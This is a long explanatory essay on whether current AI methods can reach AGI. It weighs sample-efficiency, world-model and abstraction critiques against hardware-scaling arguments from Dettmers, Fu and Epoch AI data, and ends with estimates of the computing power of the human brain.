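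Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill level at the same unfamiliar game, one after 90 units of practice and the other after 9,990. This measure divides skill by the sum of knowledge and practice, which is 100 for the first system and 10,000 for the second. The first system is therefore 100 times as intelligent by this measure, even though both play equally well.

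By this definition, a language model with an enormous number of skills may not be very intelligent, but it could still meet the usual standard for AGI. The argument therefore also needs the premise that situations nobody trained for will keep arising. If a system can handle only what its training covered, more training will let it handle more situations, but never all of them.

Supporters of scaling reply that training on enough tasks produces a model that learns quickly. GPT-3 learned small tasks from a few examples, and GPT-6 Astra outperforms people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to results Marcus (2026) quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Chollet could answer that the trillions of words used in training still count as experience, and by his formula they do. But whether AGI is feasible depends on how quickly the trained model learns something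 new, not on how much experience it needed in training.

Some evidence suggests that far cheaper methods exist. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that looks for the rule that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in an earlier ARC test at about $0.000035 each. The best contest entries of 2025 had similar scores on a private set of puzzles, at more than 5,000 times the cost. Combining AlexNot with a neural network worked better than using either alone. But Case and Danger gave AlexNot ready-made detectors for basic patterns, and Chollet's formula counts priors as well as practice against a system, so AlexNot's low computing cost doesn't by itself show that it learns efficiently.

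Chollet also said in 2024 that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", because enthusiasm for language models crowded out other research. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but it is too old to show what Chollet thinks of Astra.

### The words a child hears

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. People seem far more sample-efficient than language models, and a rough calculation gives the size of the gap. The child's daily figure is an assumption. The model's figure comes from an interview with LeCun, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). The calculation follows LeCun in treating a token as roughly one word.

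- Child: 20,000 words a day × 365 days × 10 years = 73 million words
- Language model: 20 trillion words
- Ratio: 20 trillion / 73 million = about 274,000

If the child hears only 10,000 words a day, the ratio doubles. Either way, a ten-year-old can speak fluently, follow stories and argue after hearing a tiny fraction of the words a model trains on.

Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for the present method, a larger model can make up for having fewer words only up to a point. As the number of parameters N grows without limit, the term A / N^α vanishes and leaves a loss of E + B / D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. Their fitted values were E = 1.69, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

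| Training tokens | Lowest loss for a model of unlimited size | Equivalent to guessing among |
|---|---|---|
| 73 million (the child) | 4.27 | about 70 equally likely tokens |
| 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.85 | about 6 equally likely tokens |

The exact numbers are unreliable. The first row extrapolates far below the size of the datasets Hoffmann and colleagues used, and a developer can improve on its result by training on the same words several times. But the formula implies that, with this method, compute alone cannot replace data. This argument for a missing idea follows more directly from the scaling laws than any other.

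A child's brain has been shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a network starts with random parameters. Critics of comparisons between the two usually reply that a fair one would count the experience of the child's ancestors. This objection has some merit, but the human genome has only about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and it has to describe the whole body. It can't hold much knowledge of the world compared with the tens of terabytes of text in a training set. It could hold an excellent learning procedure, which people who believe essential ideas are missing think researchers have yet to find.

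A better reply is that the inefficiency may not matter. A developer trains a model once and then runs millions of copies, while every child has to learn separately. Inefficient learning therefore adds expense, but it becomes a barrier only when data run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade, though synthetic data, which models generate, may fill the gap. But in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a system has to keep correcting itself against the real world.

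Sutskever, who once said the ideas were all there, has moved towards the doubters. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that models generalise far worse than people. He still wants large computers, but he no longer thinks they are the main thing missing.

### Predicting the world

LeCun compares children and models in bytes and gets a very different result. Twenty to thirty trillion tokens, at three bytes each, come to 60–90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of data through the optic nerve at 2 megabytes a second:

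16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 terabytes

A small child has seen about as much data as a frontier model has read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

This is in tension with the argument from word counts. If children take in that much data, they aren't learning from almost nothing, and models may be less wasteful than they look. The byte count also exaggerates how much a child has to learn from, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next. People who are blind from birth receive none of those 115 terabytes yet grow up with ordinary general intelligence, so sight can't be essential. They still hear, touch and move, so LeCun can keep his broader claim that text alone provides too little to learn from.

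His deeper objection is about prediction. In an October 2026 talk in Seoul, which IT之家 covered in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he granted that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable. Most of the real world is harder to predict. A language model can give every token a probability because it has a fixed list of tokens, but nobody can list every way the next second of a street scene might look. A system that tried to predict each pixel would waste most of its effort on details like leaves and reflections.

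LeCun therefore wants world models, which predict what will happen and what an action would change. A useful one would ignore the folds in a pedestrian's coat and predict that the pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. To plan, the system considers several actions, predicts the result of each, picks the one that brings it closest to its goal, acts, observes the result, and repeats. LeCun left Meta to build such systems at his company AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he still considers large language models a dead end.

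His favourite evidence is that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. This example is weaker than it sounds because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, and driving lessons only add the last part. Developers train language models in a similar way, with long general training followed by short specialised training.

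Language models have also started to do some of what LeCun says they can't. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, the language model Astra wrote compact notes on the state of each game and what every control did, then used them to choose its moves. Those notes are a world model in the plain sense of the term. It is still unclear whether this approach carries over from simple games to places like streets and kitchens, where the rules don't fit in a page of notes.

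### Learning from experience

Sutton agrees that language models lack something, but he doesn't think LeCun has identified it. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton said that treating world models as low-level physics simulators is an extremely narrow view of them (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). He thinks a world model should be able to answer a question like "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

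Sutton's alternative is a design called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An agent notices features of its situation and sets itself the problem of bringing about each important one. The skill it learns by solving each problem is called an option. It also learns where each option tends to lead, so it can plan in large jumps, such as "get to the airport", without considering every footstep. Its designers supply no facts about space, objects or people. Sutton admits that nobody can build OaK yet, and he thinks AGI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

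Sutton still holds to *The Bitter Lesson*, and now uses it to argue against language models because they depend on knowledge that people have already written down. In another Shanghai talk, which 金 (2026) described in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, he said that training on human data had reached its limit. He argued that language models can't judge their own behaviour or produce new knowledge because they have no goals and receive no reward.

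This is partly out of date, because it describes prediction training well but not the reinforcement learning that now follows it. The claim that these systems can't produce new knowledge, only rearrange what people already know, has held up less well. Four months after the talk, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196*.

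Sutton could fairly reply that the proof supports his preference for learning from experience over imitation. He has praised AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned mathematics by attempting proofs and seeing which ones worked. But his disagreement with the laboratories is mostly about how much of intelligence language models account for. He told Sequoia Capital that they represent roughly a quarter of it, and he considers their tendency to lose old skills while learning new ones "totally curable". These views suggest that he thinks important ideas are missing, but he may not think they are far away.

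### Abstraction and reliability

Marcus began warning in March 2022 that scaling would not deliver what its supporters hoped for. He argued that predicting words isn't the same as understanding them, and that the scaling laws might stop holding. LeCun and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly mocked him.

Three years later, Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, declared that pure scaling had failed. One of his examples was xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still invented an earthquake in Montana and couldn't label the parts of a bicycle.

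Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, fifteen times the compute multiplies the loss by 15^−0.05, or 0.87, so it should lower prediction error by about 13%. There was no reason to expect a reduction of that size to stop a model from making things up. Grok 3 is good evidence against Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, but it is consistent with the scaling laws.

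Unreliability matters more as models take on longer jobs. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. Supporters of scaling answer that models do recover, by testing their work and trying again. Marcus accepts that this helps where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but doubts that it will work as well in ordinary life, where such checks are often unavailable.

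Marcus traces the problem to abstraction. A person who understands how to reverse a list can reverse one of any length and content. A neural network that has learned from examples may do well on similar lists but fail on a much longer one. He has argued for years that developers should combine networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Genewein and colleagues mention a related argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who says that people have to reduce the world to a few deep concepts because they can take in and pass on information only slowly. On his account, a machine that can read several books in seconds is under less pressure to form such concepts.

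The best reply is that the machine can learn abstractions from human writing, which is full of them. It can also write a short program that reverses a list of any length. The network and the program together then have the exactness Marcus wants, even if the network alone lacks it.

Astra has made this argument harder to settle. Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the OpenAI product was building and using symbolic models of its surroundings. Supporters of scaling can cite the same behaviour as proof that a network learns to use symbols when it needs them. If the ability emerged from ordinary training, Marcus was right that intelligence requires symbols but wrong that developers had to build them in. If OpenAI added special machinery, he was right on both points. OpenAI has published too little to show which happened, as Marcus complains.

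Marcus's position has softened slightly. He called Astra impressive and, while still complaining about unreliable models in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), conceded that there is an argument that things are improving. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage also have an open bet, made at the end of 2024, on ten tasks that AI might master. As of September 2026, Marcus knew of no system that had managed any of them.

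### Brooks's hard problems, eight years on

Brooks took a more practical approach in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), listing seven things that AI could hardly do. The list runs from concrete abilities to more speculative ones, and AI's progress since then has been very uneven.

Reading a book was on the list because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Brooks borrowed some examples from Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son and whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Current language models routinely answer such questions. Brooks was also "supremely confident" that no AI program would meet the requirements for an MIT degree within fifty years. Few people would share that confidence after the Riemann hypothesis.

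The list also included writing and debugging computer programs, which AI can clearly do now. Genewein and colleagues cite a project that used AI to translate 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks.

For perception, Brooks described a vision system that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign because someone had stuck a few pieces of tape on it. Models have improved greatly since then, but Khoja and Hiscott described models having trouble seeing puzzles, which suggests that this item is only partly met.

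AI has also made more progress in diagnosing and repairing software than in dealing with faults around the house. OpenAI's systems have found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and drafted patches for them. Brooks had in mind a household robot that would notice that the toilet wasn't flushing and call the right person. A model could probably work out whom to call from a description of the problem, but the robot still has to notice the problem first.

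Robots' ability to handle objects has changed least. Brooks could pull his car keys out of his pocket without looking, but he wouldn't have trusted a robot to do it. The robot hand his company sold in 2017 had the same basic design as one he had programmed in 1977. In October 2026, LeCun complained that no robot can do a new job without training, which suggests that the problem is still unsolved.

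AI has done best on the items it can practise with text and code, and worst on those that need a body, as LeCun would have predicted. But a missing idea may not be the cause. Robots are expensive and the internet has few recordings of hand movements, which could also explain this. Some definitions of AGI leave out physical skills anyway. Brooks's list also shows why current failures don't prove that an idea is missing. In 2018 he doubted that deep learning would lead to human-level reading, and it went much further than he expected.

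### Extending the recipe or replacing it

If developers can fix these weaknesses by adding parts to present systems, the missing ideas may be fairly modest. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. In the current paradigm, developers train a model on prediction, tune it further and then fix its parameters. The researchers report a "relatively broad consensus" that this is not enough for AGI.

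An evolution keeps the recipe and adds something, such as continual learning, that a large research community is already working on with frontier-scale models. Genewein and colleagues think AGI will require some of these additions. A paradigm shift would be a completely new architecture or a new way of adjusting the parameters. Their examples include analogue computers, artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do, and initial training by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. They expect researchers to turn to such changes once the evolutions stop working, but think the timing is nearly impossible to forecast.

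The size of a research community is an odd measure of how new an idea is, and the boundary between evolutions and shifts is blurry. Genewein and colleagues class robust internal world models as an evolution but list explicit representations of world models as a possible shift, so LeCun's programme could be either. Replacing human data with experience from the start, as Sutton wants, would be a shift, but his work on continual learning looks like an evolution.

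They also give a theoretical reason to think present methods could go a long way. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, combines a perfect predictor with a planner. A network that learns to predict a large and varied body of data moves closer to the perfect predictor, and developers can add planning. On this argument, there may be no fundamental barrier between present methods and AGI, or even something far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues call the case neither complete nor conclusive. They assume enough data, a large enough network and a good enough training procedure, but they don't specify what would be enough. The sample-efficiency argument concerns this gap.

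In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey on the question, which asked 475 AI researchers whether scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely", as Taylor Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*.

That is a large majority, although 475 people are a small part of the field and they answered well before Astra or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The bigger difficulty is that respondents may have understood "current approaches" differently. Some may have taken it to mean larger versions of the models they had in early 2025, and others the whole line of research, including whatever its developers add next. Under the first reading, somebody who expected a language model with continual learning to reach AGI by 2028 could still have answered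 "very unlikely".

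## The case that hardware will stop improving too soon

People who think weak computers were the main obstacle expect compute to keep growing, and most of those who think ideas are missing assume the same. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI known for methods of running large models with fewer bits per number, disagrees. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argues that GPUs have nearly finished improving, that AI has one or two years of scaling left, and that AGI as people usually imagine it will therefore never arrive.

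### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

A computer has to move data to the circuits that do arithmetic. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient, but they help less with the movement because the data still has to cross the chip. Dettmers says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a small memory that keeps data close to the processor. A chip's several levels of cache all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they lie farther from the circuits that compute. According to Dettmers, memory now fills almost all of a chip's area. He thinks a manufacturer could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on one chip, but nobody could supply data fast enough to use that capacity.

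Some invented but realistic numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each. It runs on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and reads 4 terabytes a second from memory. To produce one token, the chip must read every parameter and do about two operations with each.

- Arithmetic: 200 billion operations / 10¹⁵ per second = 0.2 milliseconds
- Reading: 100 gigabytes / 4 terabytes per second = 25 milliseconds

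The arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their speed would achieve almost nothing. The usual remedy is to serve many users at once. If 125 users each need a token, the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, and the arithmetic then takes as long as the reading. This calculation ignores the separate data the chip must keep for each conversation. Dettmers points out that companies with many users can therefore run large models far more cheaply than companies with few.

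### Gains that work only once

Dettmers says GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since relied on one-off features. These were, in order, support for 16-bit numbers, tensor cores (circuits that multiply blocks of numbers in one step), high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor, hardware that fetches data in the background, and support for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

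Lower precision shows why Dettmers calls such gains one-off. Halving the bits in each number halves the data to move and can double the speed. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which can make computation up to eight times faster. Only two more halvings remain before each number is a single bit, and models lose accuracy well before that. His research on how few bits a model needs convinced him that this source of gains was exhausted, and that any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He expected some further progress from faster memory, better packaging and better ways of connecting chips within a rack, but thought the rack-level gains would run out in 2026 or 2027.

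The dates don't quite fit Dettmers's account, because some of the features he credits for GPU improvements after 2018 were already on sale by then. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory, and tensor cores appeared in 2017. A series of one-off gains can also add up to steady progress if engineers keep finding new ones, and much of the history of computing looks like that. Dettmers's argument therefore also depends on there being no more such gains to find.

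### Linear progress at exponential cost

Dettmers next argues that "linear progress needs exponential resources". He thinks this holds in most fields, because resources interfere with one another when people pool them, and because new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. He cites particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have mainly ruled theories out. The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured has the same shape.

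Dettmers argues that AI companies avoided this problem for years because GPUs were also improving exponentially, so roughly linear spending bought linear progress. Now that chips have stalled, he says, spending has to grow exponentially and will soon reach a physical limit.

The effect of a stall is easy to calculate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade, while compute per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year. Suppose a leading run costs $1 billion today (an invented figure) and training compute must keep rising fourfold a year for five years.

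| | Chips improve 1.5-fold a year | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 4⁵ = 1,024 |
| Growth in compute per dollar | 1.5⁵ = 7.6 | 1 |
| Growth in spending | 1,024 / 7.6 = 135 | 1,024 |
| Cost of a leading run in year five | $135 billion | $1,024 billion |

A stall would make the final run nearly eight times as expensive. But spending has to rise 135-fold even if chips keep improving at their usual pace. This undermines Dettmers's account of the past, because better chips never cancelled the exponential cost of scaling, and companies covered most of it by spending more. The required rise in spending also means that Dettmers could be right that scaling cannot last even if he is wrong about chips.

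### What the argument leaves open

Part of Dettmers's conclusion is about robots and has little to do with chips. He thinks a true AGI must also be able to do physical work, because he considers that the largest part of the economy. He expects robots to have a limited effect, since data about the physical world is expensive to collect, factories already use specialised machines, and many of the unsolved jobs, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, aren't worth automating. These may be good reasons to doubt household robots, but they don't apply to AGI as Google DeepMind defines it, which covers only cognitive tasks.

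Dettmers also thinks human brains have reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to feed both her own brain and her baby's if they were larger. Even if he is right, human-level intelligence fits inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. Physics therefore permits it, so his argument has to rest on the particular limits of digital chips and current methods.

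Dettmers never estimates how much compute AGI needs, which is the biggest gap in his argument. Hardware stops improving "too soon" only if it stops before reaching that amount. He credits two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, with reaching frontier performance on modest resources, which suggests that AGI may not need much more compute than companies already have. If modest resources are enough to build a frontier model, a halt in chip progress matters less.

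### Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered Dettmers within days. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads research at the cloud company Together AI on kernels, the low-level programs that tell a chip how to carry out a calculation. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his two main arguments: developers waste most of the hardware they have, and the models people can use reflect already old hardware.

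The first argument concerns utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity that a model uses. Fu puts it at about 20% for advanced training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and often below 10% in inference. The Information reported that utilisation at Elon Musk's xAI was about 11% across roughly 500,000 GPUs.

At 20% utilisation, perfect software would get five times as much training from the same chips, which equals only 14 months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. A more realistic improvement, to 40%, equals six months. Better utilisation is also a one-off gain, and it has been slow to arrive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, found that training utilisation rose by a factor of only about 1.1 a year in a small sample of 22 models. At that pace, doubling it would take seven years.

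Inference has more room for improvement, but low utilisation there isn't necessarily waste. In the example of the 100-billion-parameter model, a chip serving one user has a utilisation below 1%, however good its software, because it spends its time reading memory. Fu and Dettmers are partly describing the same idle circuits. Fu thinks better programs could use them, while Dettmers attributes the idleness to data being unable to reach them.

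Recent results favour Fu on this point. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that better software raised the output of AMD's MI355X chip on a newly released DeepSeek model 110-fold in 26 days. The first version of that software must have been very poor, so gains this large are unlikely to be regular. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues more generally that the largest gains come from designing models, kernels and chips together, because several twofold improvements can multiply to 100-fold.

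Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware, because a company must buy chips, build a data centre, train a model and test it before anyone can use the result. The models of late 2025 were therefore a poor guide to what clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest GPUs could produce. This reply was also a prediction, and later events supported it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on such a cluster, and Astra was strong enough for the company's president to announce the AGI era, though better training methods probably account for some of its strength.

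Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) and agreed on more than their titles suggest. Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming there is. Dettmers said that agents should write 90% of code and text, and that people who don't use them will fall behind. Both already find the technology very useful, but they disagree about how far it can go.

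### Chips since 2018

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives newer growth rates to set beside Google DeepMind's.

| Growth per year | Genewein and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5× | 1.49× since 2023 |
| Spending | 2.5× (on hardware) | 3.5× (cost of training runs) |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4× | 5× since 2020 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | not given | 2.5× since 2024 |

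The first row contradicts Dettmers. In the analysis behind it, Epoch AI compared 24 chips, weighted them by how much buyers spent on each, and corrected for inflation. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%.

Lower precision can't explain this result, because Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it was handling. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers gets the same score for both. Tensor cores can't explain it either, because AI chips already had them, or something similar, by 2023.

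Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over this longer period of nine years, performance per dollar again grew by 49% a year. If it had peaked in 2018, nearly all of the 37-fold gain would have had to come between 2016 and 2018.

Hardware gains come in bursts, so a slow period can look like the end of progress. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

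Dettmers could reply that Epoch AI measured peak arithmetic, much of which he thinks is useless because memory can't keep up. Epoch AI's index for inference is a better test because it includes memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If memory had been falling further behind, the index should have grown more slowly than raw compute. This is evidence against the claim that the extra FLOP/s of new chips are mostly useless, but one year of growth doesn't prove Dettmers wrong about the long run, since some of it may come from the rack-level progress he expected to end by 2027.

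The price comparison stops at the end of 2025, but chips kept improving after that. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips through its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped became about 20% more powerful.

### Have training runs kept growing?

Data on training runs support Dettmers's argument more than data on chips do. The largest run Epoch AI had on record in 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. The record therefore rose less than twofold between the summer of 2025 and September 2026, whereas growth of fourfold a year would have raised it about fivefold.

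Two data points make a poor trend, and companies rarely publish these numbers, so a larger run may have gone unreported. A shortage of machines is also an unlikely explanation. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, the largest known, has the power of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Even at Fu's 20% utilisation, that one site could do this much in 100 days:

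1.5 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 × 8.64 million seconds = 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is more than two and a half times the count for Astra. Companies seem to have chosen to use their machines in other ways. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the leading developers put a lot of compute into experiments to find the best training method before committing to an expensive run. It also says that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller rivals. That fits Dettmers's view that scale alone brings diminishing returns, but it could also be because xAI's methods were worse than its competitors'.

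### Money, power and parts

Spending has grown quickly enough to keep scaling going. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion that year, though some of that pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its plans cost far more than it earns, but *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that a lack of financing probably wouldn't be the first thing to stop the leading companies.

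The supply of chips may be a tighter limit. Leading developers have been able to grow their computing power faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half. If a developer with an eighth of the total grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year and reach 100% after three years. Well before then, it could grow only as fast as factories could make chips.

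Memory is part of the same problem, because an AI chip is of little use without enough high-bandwidth memory. The shortage affects agents most, because an agent that works for hours builds up a long record of what it has read and done, and the chip must keep data on all of it in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicted in May 2026 that demand for this kind of work would soon outgrow supply. The expected result is higher prices for the best models and a shift by ordinary users to smaller ones, which would slow the spread of AI more than research. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply.

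Power takes longer to arrange. The largest data centres use about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. If chips stopped getting more efficient, the 1,024-fold increase in the earlier example would need as much electricity as a billion homes, about seven times as many as the United States has. So without better chips, the five-year scenario would require too much power as well as too much money.

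The growth of individual sites may already be slowing. According to Epoch AI, the record for the most powerful data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would reach about 6 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, one of the largest planned sites, should have only 3.7 million by then. Developers can avoid this limit by training one model across several sites.

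Developers will find it harder to replace the gains from longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because chips and methods improve while a run is under way, and at some point a company does better by starting later. Epoch AI thinks growth in training compute could slow after 2027 as a result, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

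### The forecast after one year

In December 2025 Dettmers wrote that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, and that scaling in 2026 and 2027 would need to produce more than it did in 2025.

In 2026 the computing power of newly sold chips kept doubling every nine months, and models' capabilities did not plateau. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, a record and above the pre-Astra trend. The one-year version of the forecast has failed. The two-year version, which runs until December 2027, also looks unlikely to come true, because most of the data centres that will open by then are already under construction.

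Dettmers's principle that linear progress needs exponential resources has held up better. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the same index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, while training compute has grown exponentially. That fits his principle, although the index's units are partly a matter of choice, and the same progress could look curved on another scale. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, so companies got more from each year of growth in compute after they found a new way to use it.

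The evidence for a limit on spending is much stronger than the evidence for a limit on chips. If the $700 billion that the cloud companies are investing in 2026 grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass $10 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of world output. Investors might pay that for machines that could do most human work, but they would be unlikely to pay it for anything less. If spending levelled off and only chips improved, a developer's compute would take nearly six years to grow tenfold, compared with less than two at the recent pace.

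## How much computing power general intelligence needs

Whether hardware will stop improving too soon depends on how much computing power general intelligence needs. If it needs ten times what a leading developer has now, a slowdown will delay it by a few years. If it needs a billion times as much, growth will probably stop long before reaching that level. Most estimates start with the human brain because it is the only system that everybody agrees has general intelligence. Published estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations a second.

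### Four ways to measure a brain

Much of that spread comes from what people count. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared the main methods after consulting more than 30 experts.

One method takes the computing power a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec's retina calculation, the classic example, gave 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got the same figure from software that locates sounds, and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. The figures agree fairly closely, but they depend on the assumptions that one part is typical of the whole brain and that the program does everything the tissue does. Carlsmith gives them less weight for these reasons. Some estimates based on neural networks that imitate retinal cells are higher.

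Carlsmith relies most on counting the signals between neurons. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels to its synapses, the junctions where it affects other neurons. The count goes like this:

- Synapses: 10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 to 10,000 each = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵
- Spikes arriving at each synapse: 0.1 to 1 per second
- Total, at one operation per arrival: 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

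Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, which would raise the total at least a hundredfold. But one calculation that Carlsmith cites found that if every neuron averaged just 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

Counting one operation per arrival leaves out what makes a neuron fire and how synapses change during learning. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows that models of firing need very different amounts of computation. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents ions flowing through the cell membrane, takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond for each neuron. A simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and can reproduce slightly more of the known features of firing. For 10¹¹ neurons, the two models would need roughly 10¹⁷ and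 10¹⁵ operations a second. Allowing for firing and learning, Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to copy a human brain in software at several levels of detail. Copying a brain is a more demanding goal than building a general intelligence.

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s | Memory, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
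| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Every neuron's spikes | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| The chemistry of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The second row covers much the same events as Carlsmith's count but is at least a thousand times higher, mainly because the simulation updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, while Carlsmith counts only the arrivals. The row's figure also doesn't match its own inputs, which multiply to 10¹⁹, as Carlsmith noticed. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most people expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spikes and metabolism, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

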